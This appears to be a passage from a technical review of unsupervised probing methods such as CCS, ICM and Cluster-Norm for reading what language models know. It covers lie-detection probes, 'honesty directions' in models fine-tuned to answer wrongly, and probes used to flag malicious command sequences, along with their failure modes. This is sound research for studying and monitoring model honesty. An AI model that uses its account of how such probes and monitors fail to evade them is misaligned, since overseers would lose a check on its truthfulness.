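The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. On its own it is useless, because a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything satisfies it perfectly. The confidence loss rules this out by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. It is just as useless alone, because a probe can satisfy it by calling every text false. Only the sum of the two punishes both shortcuts:

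| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Burns and colleagues train the probe from ten random starting points and keep the version with the lowest loss. For a new question, they average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

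With 0.2 and 0.9, the average is (0.2 + (1 − 0.9)) / 2 = 0.15, so the answer is "No", but the loss is the same. Burns and colleagues therefore had to use test accuracy to choose which side was "true".

### The 2022 results

The study covered six models of three designs. RoBERTa and DeBERTa read a whole text at once and can't easily write answers. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the reply. GPT-J predicts one token after another, as today's chat models do, and was the only model of this kind in the study.

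The ten datasets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles, whether one text supports another, causes and story endings, yes/no questions about passages, and physical common sense. The researchers took 1,000 questions from each (500 from COPA, a small set about causes and effects), used 60% for training without labels, and tested on the other 40%. They describe using 8 to 13 prompts per dataset, although their appendix lists only five for QNLI.

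The output baseline differed between models. For RoBERTa and DeBERTa, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and used the score for "follows" minus the score for "contradicts" as the logit margin. CCS used the same fine-tuned models. With T5 and UnifiedQA, the probe used representations from the encoder, while the prompted answer came from the decoder.

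These are the average accuracies in per cent, without T0:

| | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60.1 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 76.8 | 62.8 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Supervised probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |
| CCS minus calibrated zero-shot | −2.2 | +2.2 | +5.7 | +12.7 | +1.7 | +4.0 |

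The headline gain of 4 points is CCS's improvement over calibrated zero-shot prompting, the stronger baseline. The gain over uncalibrated zero-shot is 8.4 points, but 4.4 of those come from calibration alone. CCS closes only about a quarter of the gap between calibrated zero-shot and the supervised probe.

The average gain depends heavily on T5 and falls to about 1.9 points without it. On RoBERTa, CCS is less accurate than the calibrated output. Burns and colleagues put the standard error of their averages at no more than 0.8 points, so the 4-point gain is highly significant for these five models. It is much weaker evidence about language models in general, because the five gains have a standard deviation of 5.6 points. This gives their mean a standard error of 2.5 points, and a t-test on them gives a p-value of about 0.18.

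Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. This was reasonable, since T0 had already learned from the labels. T0's calibrated output was 90.5% accurate, the same as the supervised probe, compared with 77.6% for CCS. Including T0 would have reduced CCS's mean gain over calibrated output to 1.2 points.

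T0 also fits a pattern in the other models. UnifiedQA is T5 with further training on question answering. Calibrated zero-shot is 21.6 points more accurate for UnifiedQA than for T5, but CCS is only 10.6 points more accurate, so CCS's advantage over calibrated zero-shot shrinks from 12.7 points in T5 to 1.7 in UnifiedQA. Three related models can't establish a rule, but CCS seems to have helped most when the model had not been trained to answer this sort of question. Modern chat models have had a great deal of such training.

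### Prompts, transfer and simpler methods

CCS was less sensitive to wording than prompting. The standard deviation of accuracy across prompts averaged 3.2 points for CCS and 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot prompting. Some of this difference may arise because CCS trained on all the prompts for a dataset together, while zero-shot prompting used each one separately.

A probe could do well on one dataset by learning a quirk of that dataset, such as which of two labels is more often right. Burns and colleagues checked for this by training on each dataset and testing on all the others. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8%, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset, so a quirk of one dataset is an unlikely explanation. However, the probe got some help from each new dataset, because the researchers recalculated the means μ⁺ and μ⁻ from that dataset's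 unlabelled questions.

CCS also needed surprisingly little data. It sometimes worked with a single contrast pair, though the results then varied widely between datasets.

Two simpler methods came close to the same accuracy without the CCS loss. Both start from the difference between the two halves of each pair, after subtracting the means:

- One takes the top principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most, and splits the questions at zero. It averaged 70.1%.
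- The other looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, by minimising the variance within the clusters relative to the total variance. It averaged 70.2%.

About three quarters of the 4-point gain is therefore available without asking for probabilities that add up to one. The research group EleutherAI later showed why the principal component works at all. If a and b are the scores of the two halves along some direction, then

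variance(a − b) = variance(a) + variance(b) − 2 × covariance(a, b)

This is large when both scores vary a lot and one tends to rise as the other falls. Maximising it is a looser way of requiring the two halves to get opposite answers. Neither this nor the CCS loss includes a term for truth, so any other property that differs between the halves could satisfy them.

### When the output is unreliable

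CCS was originally meant to get right answers from models whose replies are wrong. Burns and colleagues tested this by placing seven questions with absurd answers before each prompt. One answer was that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They expected the models to imitate this text and answer the real question wrongly too.

Only one model's output suffered much. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the misleading text:

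| | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | +1.3 | −0.8 | +3.2 | −2.8 | −9.5 |
| CCS | +0.1 | −3.1 | −0.5 | +1.7 | +1.7 |

UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% with prompting but rose from 82.1% to 83.8% with CCS, so CCS's lead grew from 1.7 points to 12.9. DeBERTa's accuracy fell more with CCS than with prompting.

The false answers probably did not cause UnifiedQA's drop. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, and they suggest that the model may have handled such unusual input badly. On film reviews without the prefix, UnifiedQA's most likely replies were "positive" and "negative". With the prefix, many of the most likely tokens were numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix, so the forced choice compared two words that the model was unlikely to write.

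The probe's location also mattered. CCS kept its accuracy when applied to UnifiedQA's encoder, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% when applied to the decoder, nearly as large a drop as in the output's accuracy. This suggests that the errors arose after the encoder had processed the question. It also means that a probe on a model's last layers may be no more reliable than the model's reply.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately made the output uninformative. They took a DeBERTa model without fine-tuning, put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt instead of at the end, and read both the logits and the hidden state at the last token. On Amazon reviews, CCS scored 93.7% and a calibrated output baseline scored 71.6%. This is good evidence that CCS doesn't merely copy the output. But it is an artificial measure of what a probe adds, because nobody who wanted the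 model's answer would look for it at the last token of such a prompt.

### Attempts to improve CCS

In the 2022 results, CCS was only 61.7% accurate on GPT-J, compared with 78.1% for a supervised probe on the same hidden states. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, investigated why CCS does poorly on models that predict one token at a time, and improved its performance on them. They also added "early exit" baselines, which apply the model's own output layer to the hidden states of an earlier layer. If an early exit matches a probe on the same layer, the probe's gain over the model's final output comes from stopping early, and the model's own output weights are enough to achieve it.

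They also decided which side of the probe means "true" without using test labels, through an idea that Burns and colleagues had described but not used in their main results. Suppose the probe puts statements A and B on opposite sides. One of them must be true and the other false, so "A and B" is false and "A or B" is true. The side where the probe puts "A and B" is therefore the false side. This works only if the model represents combined statements as reliably as simple ones.

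EleutherAI took a different approach in spring 2023. Its method, VINC-S, starts from the principal-component probe and looks for the direction w that maximises a weighted sum of four terms:

- the variance of the scores, so that the probe is confident
- negative covariance between the two halves of a pair, so that they get opposite answers
- agreement between paraphrases of the same statement
- the distance between the average true and average false statement, where some labels are available

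Each term has the form wᵀAw for some matrix A, so the best direction is the leading eigenvector of the combined matrix. A computer can find it directly, without the repeated random starts that CCS needs.

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on Quirky Models, which are fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" does. The researchers trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on harder questions with "Bob". Averaged over all layers, VINC-S with its best settings had an AUC of 0.648. A probe that used the direction between the average true and average false statement scored 0.63, and the principal-component probe scored 0.611.

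The team called the project's empirical side "largely unsuccessful". The differences were small, and the term that favors opposite answers for the two halves made the probes worse on average across all layers. This is some evidence against the main idea of CCS, which relies on the same constraint, although the test differs a lot from the 2022 benchmarks.

*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package that contains the original CCS, a version with a faster training procedure, an unsupervised form of VINC-S called VINC, and supervised probes for comparison. The faster version of CCS chooses which side means "true" using Platt scaling, which multiplies the probe's score by one number and adds another. A negative multiplier swaps the answers. Fitting these two numbers normally requires labelled examples, and VINC-S also used labelled examples to choose its sign,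 so probes described as unsupervised often depend on labels for this last step.

In *Adapting the Contrast-Consistent Search Method to Multiclass Classification*, a Stanford student project, Zancaneli, Hernández and Pfeffer extended CCS from two answers to four, but their results were mostly close to the 25% expected from guessing. Their highest CCS accuracy in an individual experiment was 36.2%, on a reading-comprehension test, after they had tried many settings. They report a best result of 43.6% in the abstract and 43.2% in the summary table, but in the individual experiments both figures appear only as accuracies of a supervised probe. They used small models and did not compare CCS with zero-shot prompting.

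### Getting more from the output without labels

Burns and colleagues compared plain prompting with an unsupervised probe, CCS, which also had hundreds of unlabelled questions to learn from. Methods that use only a model's outputs can learn from such questions too. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) developed one, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM labels a whole set of questions using only the model's output probabilities, then fine-tunes the model on those labels.

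ICM searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × Σ log P(label | question, all other labelled questions) − number of contradictions

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from the others when the prompt includes the others as worked examples. It is high when all the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises, such as "True" for correct solutions and "False" for wrong ones. The constant α, initially 50, sets the weight of the sum. Counting contradictions prevents a trivial solution in which every label is the same. For example, two different answers to one maths problem can't both be correct.

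The search starts with random labels on a few questions, typically eight. At each step it picks a question, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks over time. A change that lowers the score by 2 therefore has an 82% chance of being kept at first, but only about a 17% chance after 2,500 steps. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search move away from poor initial labels.

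Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Meta's Llama 3.1 models, using the versions without chat training. They used the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K, where the task is to judge solutions to school maths problems. They used the 70-billion-parameter model for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and for Alpaca, where the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two replies. Accuracy is in per cent:

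| | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 |
| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's labels | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| Fine-tuning on benchmark or human labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | 65.5 |

Zero-shot prompting of the same models was often no better than guessing, even with a carefully optimised prompt, so CCS may well have beaten it on the first two datasets. A study that made only that comparison could have reported a large gain from probing. But ICM was 10 to 28 points more accurate than CCS, even though the comparison favoured CCS: Wen and colleagues reported its accuracy at its best layer and with the better of its two labellings.

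ICM has an advantage over CCS because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, whereas CCS fits one linear direction to a fixed model. A linear probe trained on ICM's labels would be a closer comparison. Even so, the results undermine a common reading of the 2022 study, that beating a model's zero-shot answers requires using its internal representations. On these three tasks, the output probabilities contained enough information to produce much better answers.

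ICM also largely avoids the problem of deciding which side means "true", because its labels are words the model already associates with right and wrong. When Wen and colleagues started the search with entirely wrong labels, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately. They also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, and on average it scored as well as one trained with human labels.

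ICM fails when nothing leads the model to favor the intended pattern. Wen and colleagues built a dataset of poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to choose the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing. Another possible weakness is that Llama's training data included the public benchmarks. Wen and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no access to that data.

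*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why ICM works. It treats ICM, debate between copies of a model, and repeated self-labelling as ways to find answers that are jointly likely under the pretrained model. On this account, the pretrained model acts as a prior that discourages arbitrary patterns, much as a penalty on large weights does in an ordinary probe.

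### Comparisons from 2026

ICM's elaborate search may not be necessary. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested simpler methods on the same datasets in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. In one of them, bootstrapped few-shot prompting, the model labels some questions, those labeled questions become worked examples in the next prompt, and the process repeats. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that this method produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute.

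Canavan and colleagues then tested how well methods work without the conveniences of the usual benchmarks, such as balanced answers. They compared zero-shot prompting, bootstrapped prompting, CCS, the principal-component probe and a probe with random weights on Llama 3.1. No method was reliable. For instance, adding a professor's opinion to maths problems lowered most methods' scores by more than 10 points.

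Canavan and colleagues also trained CCS and the principal-component probe on unbalanced sets of GSM8K solutions. When every solution was correct, both probes did much worse than with a balanced set. This is expected from the way CCS subtracts means, which removes whatever all the correct solutions have in common. But when every solution was wrong, both probes did at least as well as with a balanced set. They describe this result as surprising, since subtracting means should have made the probes fail here too.

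A more practical test measured how well the methods could distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. In real use, nearly all the available examples would be safe. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, neither the prompting methods nor the unsupervised probes had an AUC above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, with no examples of commands, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. With the 8-billion-parameter model, its AUC was only 0.67, lower than the 0.75 that CCS reached when half of its training examples were malicious.

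## Re-analyses and stress tests of unsupervised probes

Other researchers began re-running CCS within months of its publication. They confirmed that it can be accurate on ordinary benchmarks but disputed the explanation for its success. Some also found that certain small changes to the text made the probe sort questions by something other than the right answer.

### How special is the CCS direction?

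Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, retested CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, two of the original six models. He used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, so his results apply to questions whose answers are easy to read from the hidden states.

One result favoured CCS. Burns and colleagues had trained a separate probe for each dataset. Roger trained a single probe on all the datasets together and found no significant loss of accuracy, which would not have been possible if the probe had relied on a different quirk in each dataset.

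He then scored untrained probes with random weights, again counting whichever labelling was more accurate. On some of the easier datasets, they averaged 75%. Chance and the choice of labelling would account for only about 2 of the 25 points above guessing. Most of the rest must come from differences between the texts that correlate with the right answer, and these differences must be large if random directions can detect them.

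A CCS co-author replied in the comments, agreeing that random probes are a better baseline than 50% but doubting that they would do so well on most models and datasets. He also pointed out that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts errors to a fifth. Roger's test covers two models on easy datasets, so it doesn't show how close random probes would have come to the original 71.2% average.

Roger also trained CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, accuracy fell from 92% to just 91% after he excluded the first direction, and declined only slightly over 20 rounds. He concluded that the model has many "truth-like" features and that it might be hard to find the one that represents its beliefs.

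The CCS author had a simpler explanation. If a hidden state had 20 numbers, all 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, each number would classify every text correctly. The 20 directions would be at right angles to one another but contain the same information. Another of Roger's tests supports this explanation. He removed the direction that joins the average true state to the average false one, which in the toy example sets all 20 numbers to zero. Both CCS and supervised probes then fell to about 50% accuracy.

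Many directions work, which matters little if the goal is only to get right answers. Having many working directions matters more in experiments that delete a feature to see whether the model uses it, because deleting the CCS direction leaves nearly all of the information in place.

### New questions and different endings

A probe that gives every text the same probability p has a CCS loss of p² + (2p − 1)², which reaches its minimum of 0.2 at p = 0.4. Roger found that trained CCS probes sometimes had a loss above 0.2 on new questions, because they often rated both halves of a pair as true or both as false.

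These probes could still give the right answer. If p⁺ is 0.95 and p⁻ is 0.6, the loss is 0.55² + 0.6² = 0.66, more than three times the constant guess's loss. The average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is 0.675, so the probe answers "Yes". High accuracy on new questions is therefore no evidence that the probe's outputs behave like consistent probabilities.

A figure in the original paper had shown much better-behaved probabilities, but they came from the training questions. The CCS author acknowledged that the paper had not mentioned this. He added that accuracy matters more than the loss, and that researchers can include new questions in the training set because CCS needs no labels. This defence is fair for a fixed batch of questions, but less so for someone who wants to train a probe once and use it on questions as they arrive.

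GPT-J's results also depended on the last few words of the text. Adding a full stop after the answer made no difference, but adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer. The same suffixes did not affect a supervised probe, so the hidden states still contained the information. The suffixes reduced CCS's accuracy less when Roger read the hidden states eight layers earlier, and they had no effect on UnifiedQA. He speculates that GPT-J's final layers discard information that doesn't help to predict the next token.

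Roger also warned that the code released with the paper contained major bugs. He didn't say how they affected the published results, but his modified version still reached 92% on UnifiedQA, so the bugs are unlikely to explain CCS's success on that model.

### Does the consistency requirement do anything?

In May 2023, Scott Emmons argued that CCS works mainly because of its contrast pairs. He pointed to the original results, in which the principal-component probe, which has no consistency loss, was 97 to 98% as effective as CCS, according to the summary in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023).

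That percentage slightly overstates how close the simpler probe comes to CCS, because guessing already scores 50%. Measured by accuracy above chance, the simpler probe achieves about 95% of what CCS does, so Emmons's point still holds.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind found more support for it in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They ran k-means, a standard method that groups points around their averages, on the differences between the two halves of each pair. In a forum post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues report that k-means did roughly as well as CCS, often with a higher average, and varied much less between runs.

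CCS and the principal-component probe also tended to give the same answers. Two independent classifiers that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of yes/no questions. Farquhar and colleagues found more agreement than this kind of calculation predicts in every case they examined.

### Two theorems about the loss

The CCS loss has no term for truth. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, for any division of the questions into two groups, some probe makes exactly that division and has a loss of zero.

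The proof takes only a few lines. Let h be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for questions in the other. The groups can be completely arbitrary, such as questions with an odd or an even number of letters. Now define a probe by

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

Its two losses are

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The second is zero because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is (h + h) / 2 = h. The probe therefore outputs the question's group and achieves a perfect loss.

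Their second theorem covers probes with a loss above zero. For any such probe and any division of the questions, there is another probe with the same loss that makes that division. Wherever the original probe's answer disagrees with the division, replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ reverses the answer and leaves the loss unchanged.

For this proof, Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric confidence loss, which rewards probabilities near 1 as much as those near 0. The original loss favours low probabilities, so its best constant guess is 0.4 instead of 0.5. The same conclusion holds for the original loss if p⁺ and p⁻ are swapped, because swapping them changes neither of its terms.

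As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems prove that these probes exist as functions, but CCS can fit only linear ones. This restriction may not exclude much on the training questions. With one prompt, 600 questions produce 1,200 hidden states, and a linear probe on GPT-J has 4,096 weights, usually enough to fit almost any division of so few points. A probe is less likely to fit new questions by accident. Which division carries over to them depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, so we need experiments to find out what CCS finds in practice.

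### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran these experiments on Chinchilla, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 that Google trained to follow instructions. They trained each probe from 50 random starting points and reported all the results, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss.

In the first experiment, they took film reviews and appended "Banana" to a random half of them and "Shed" to the other half, using the same word for both texts in a contrast pair. The unsupervised probes had judged the sentiment of the reviews well from Chinchilla's hidden states without these words, but accuracy fell to 50% when they were added. The principal-component probe and k-means now separated "Banana" from "Shed". The result of CCS depended on its starting point, and in many runs it separated the two words perfectly. Keeping the run with the lowest loss wouldn't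 reliably fix this, because by the first theorem a probe for the words can have as low a loss as one for sentiment.

The second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The unsupervised probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Stating her opinion once was enough to produce this result with Chinchilla and T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL needed several mentions, and the researchers used five.

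This prompt invites the model to agree with Alice. After her opinion, it continues with "What do you think? I think it is", which makes her answer a likely continuation. The probe may have detected which ending was more likely. If so, it would classify film reviews poorly, but its output would not be arbitrary.

The third experiment only implied Alice's opinion. The task was to choose the topic of a text from two options, and worked examples showed Alice answering incorrectly whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes trained on Chinchilla predicted Alice's wrong answer. These probes did well on other topics, so they hadn't failed to learn the task. The principal-component probe and k-means remained accurate on both kinds of text, as did the probes on T5-FLAN-XXL.

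Farquhar and colleagues also built a dataset of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, hoping to show that CCS would predict those beliefs. The experiment was inconclusive because most of the probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. The researchers list a bug in their code as one possible reason.

These experiments undermine the expectation that CCS will find the right answer in a new dataset, but not its accuracy with ordinary prompts. Farquhar and colleagues also got high accuracy on film reviews before adding distractions, though their probes were less accurate on BoolQ and, with T5-11B, near chance on the topic task. Without labels, a researcher can't see that a probe is tracking an unnoticed pattern, such as, in Farquhar and colleagues' example, whether a question begins with "What" or "Why". Prompting has an advantage here because the prompt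 specifies what to judge, whereas CCS gets only the pairs of texts.

In their forum post, the researchers are more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to help directly with AI alignment strategies, and 70% confident that the same is true of the wider family of unsupervised methods based on consistency. They argue that a capable model will also represent what other people believe, and that those beliefs can be just as consistent as its own.

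### How the distraction gets through

A reader of the post asked how CCS could find the word "Banana", since it looks for numbers that differ between the two halves of a pair and both halves end in "Banana".

One of the researchers answered that the model seems to represent a combination of the sentiment label and the final word. Suppose one number in the hidden state takes these values:

| Text ends in | Value |
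|---|---|
| "positive. Banana" | 1 |
| "negative. Banana" | −1 |
| "positive. Shed" | −1 |
| "negative. Shed" | 1 |

The "positive" and "negative" texts each average zero, so subtracting their means, as CCS does, changes nothing. The first half of each pair minus the second is 2 for every "Banana" review and −2 for every "Shed" review. The number has opposite signs in the two halves of each pair and a large spread, and the loss rewards only these two properties.

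In the Alice experiment, the corresponding number indicates whether Alice's opinion and the label at the end are the same word. Farquhar and colleagues mention this possibility themselves, and it would mean that their probe detected a match between two words rather than a representation of what Alice believes.

The researcher said that plots of the hidden states, which the paper didn't include, supported this account. The researcher also said it was speculation that models do this more generally.

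### Cluster-Norm

If that account is right, a small change should help, which is to subtract the averages separately within each group of reviews. Within the "Banana" reviews, the average is 1 for "positive" texts and −1 for "negative" ones, so subtracting those averages reduces the number to zero everywhere. But the probe has no labels showing which reviews belong together.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, find the groups automatically. They average the two hidden states of each contrast pair, cluster the averages, and then subtract the means and equalise the spread separately in each cluster. Every pair contains one true and one false text, so information about truth should largely cancel out in the average. A feature that both texts share, such as ending in "Banana", remains and determines the clusters. The method would fail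 if the averages contained information about the right answer, because it could then subtract some of that too.

They tested it on Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, training on 70% of the questions and testing on the rest. The first two rows below use film reviews. The other three use CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims that includes many common misconceptions, with three different prompts. The first column shows the accuracy of the model's own zero-shot answers, taken from an appendix to the paper. Figures are in per cent, and "PC" stands for the principal-component probe.

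| | Zero-shot | CCS | CCS, Cluster-Norm | PC | PC, Cluster-Norm | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 86 (without the words) | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | 59 | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Ordinary prompt | 72 | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| "Literal" prompt | 71 | 73 | 74 | 79 | 79 | 81 |
| "Professor" prompt | 65 | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

With random words, Cluster-Norm closed 24 points of the 41-point gap between CCS and the supervised probe. It also worked for CCS when the prompt included Alice's opinion, but it barely changed the principal-component probe. Across six models, the clustered probes were usually more accurate than the originals, though in the Alice experiment they did worse on Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft.

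The original problem was also milder in Mistral-7B than in Chinchilla. When Alice's opinion was present, most CCS probes on Mistral-7B were close to chance, but only a few predicted her opinion.

### Changing the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues introduced a comparison of unsupervised probes on TruthfulQA under an ordinary prompt and two alternatives. The "literal" prompt tells the model to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt says that a Professor Smith was given these same instructions, and then introduces the professor's answers. Both alternatives made the probes on Chinchilla more accurate than the ordinary prompt did. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions shouldn't affect a method that detects what a model knows.

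On Mistral-7B, a supervised probe scored 81% with all three prompts, so the answers were equally easy to extract with labels in each case. This is evidence against the idea that the instructions change what the model computes, at least as measured by a supervised probe. The principal-component probe, which uses no labels, found a less accurate direction when the prompt was ordinary. Cluster-Norm didn't help, presumably because there was no separate distraction to remove.

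Laurito and colleagues switched to CommonClaim because they considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous. When they repeated the test on TruthfulQA, accuracy varied too much between probes for them to draw a conclusion.

### What the stress tests mean for the gain over prompting

The zero-shot column allows a comparison between the principal-component probe and prompting on CommonClaim. The probe is 6 points less accurate with the ordinary prompt, 8 points more accurate with the literal prompt and 14 points more accurate with the professor prompt. Much of the 14-point gain arises because the professor prompt lowered the accuracy of Mistral's own answers. With the best prompt for each method, the probe is 7 points more accurate (79% against 72%), although this comparison chooses both prompts by their accuracy on the test questions.

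On film reviews with the random words added, the repaired CCS probe is 77% accurate, 9 points below the model's accuracy when asked directly about the reviews without those words. When the prompt includes Alice's opinion, the repaired probe is 18 points more accurate than the model's answer, while ordinary CCS is 3 points less accurate.

The prompted answers may understate what the output contains. Gemma-7B, a model from Google, scored 51% on the film reviews, about what it would get by giving the same answer every time. Laurito and colleagues did not adjust the threshold when measuring zero-shot accuracy, so calibration could reduce some of these gains.

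The gap was largest when they repeated the experiment with Alice's implied dislike of companies. On texts about companies, Mistral's own accuracy fell from 96% to 39%, while the principal-component probe scored 100%. CCS was also accurate in most runs, and unlike on Chinchilla, no CCS probe predicted Alice's wrong answers. Laurito and colleagues suspect the difference is due to size, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters.

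The 61-point gain is weaker evidence for probing than it appears, because the prompt asked what Alice would say, after examples in which she deliberately got companies wrong. A model that continued this pattern was marked wrong for following the prompt. Its accuracy on other topics also dropped, from 98% to 62%. These errors are harder to justify, because Alice had answered questions on those topics correctly and the principal-component probe got every one of them right. In this case the probe recovered correct answers that a misleading prompt had kept the model from giving, which was the original purpose of CCS.

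### Negation and rewording

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth and changes little else, so it is a good test of whether a probe responds to truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined CCS and a supervised method by Azaria and Mitchell that trains a small neural network on hidden states. They used LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta, and concluded that both methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Their shorter paper, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, describes the same experiments.

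The supervised probes did not generalise to negated statements. CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, according to Farquhar and colleagues' summary of the finding. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found truth, a conclusion the first theorem later made precise.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that a probe's success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. To test this, the researchers train four kinds of probe on ordinary statements about six topics and apply them to the negated versions, using Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. If the hypothesis is right, failures on a 2023 model are weak evidence that probes will fail on stronger models.

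Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal have built a test of negation for CCS itself. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, pair a harmful statement about a social group with a safe one that contradicts it, then add "Yes" or "No" to each. A CCS probe gives four probabilities: s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and t⁺ and t⁻ for the harmful one. Their contradiction index is

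s⁺ × t⁺ + s⁻ × t⁻

The index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. In one of the paper's examples, s⁺ is 0.92 and t⁺ is 0.14, so the "No" probabilities are 0.08 and 0.86 and the index is (0.92 × 0.14) + (0.08 × 0.86) ≈ 0.20. If the probe instead gives both statements high probabilities, 0.85 and 0.88, the index rises to 0.77.

A second measure, polar consistency, compares the probability of accepting one statement with that of rejecting the other:

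½ × [(s⁺ − t⁻)² + (s⁻ − t⁺)²]

The measure is negative if the probe prefers the safe statement with one ending and the harmful statement with the other. Values near zero are supposed to be good, but a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything also scores zero, so the measure is informative only together with the probe's accuracy.

The researchers applied both measures to 16 models, keeping only layers where CCS separated safe from harmful statements with at least 62.5% accuracy. In models with 2 billion or more parameters, 52% of layers passed and 28% reached 75% accuracy. In smaller models, only 19% passed and fewer than 2% reached 75%. In many layers, therefore, CCS did not separate the statements well enough for its consistency to be considered.

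Where it did work, it seems to have responded to the meaning of "not". Replacing the word with the meaningless string "ttt" changed polar consistency by an average of 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 in the larger models. Switching between strict negations and freer rewordings changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The test is meant to diagnose the probe rather than improve its accuracy. It also measures the difference between safe and harmful statements, not between true and false ones.

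*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a much less reassuring result on rewording. It studied an "honesty direction" in models fine-tuned to give wrong answers. This direction doesn't come from CCS, but the test would suit any linear probe. The direction's AUC was at least 0.9997 in all five model architectures when questions kept their original wording. It dropped to between 0.52 and 0.59 on 106 held-out questions reworded in three ways: by replacing individual words, changing the sentence structure, or translating the question into another language and back.

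The type of rewording hardly mattered. For each model, the three scores were within 0.02 of one another, so replacing a few words lowered the AUC about as much as translating the whole question twice. If the 106 items were split evenly between the two classes, the standard error of the AUC at chance would be about 0.056, and even the best score would not be clearly above 0.5. A direction can therefore have a near-perfect AUC on one set of wordings and be almost useless on the same kind of question worded differently.

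## Benchmark comparisons with labelled training questions

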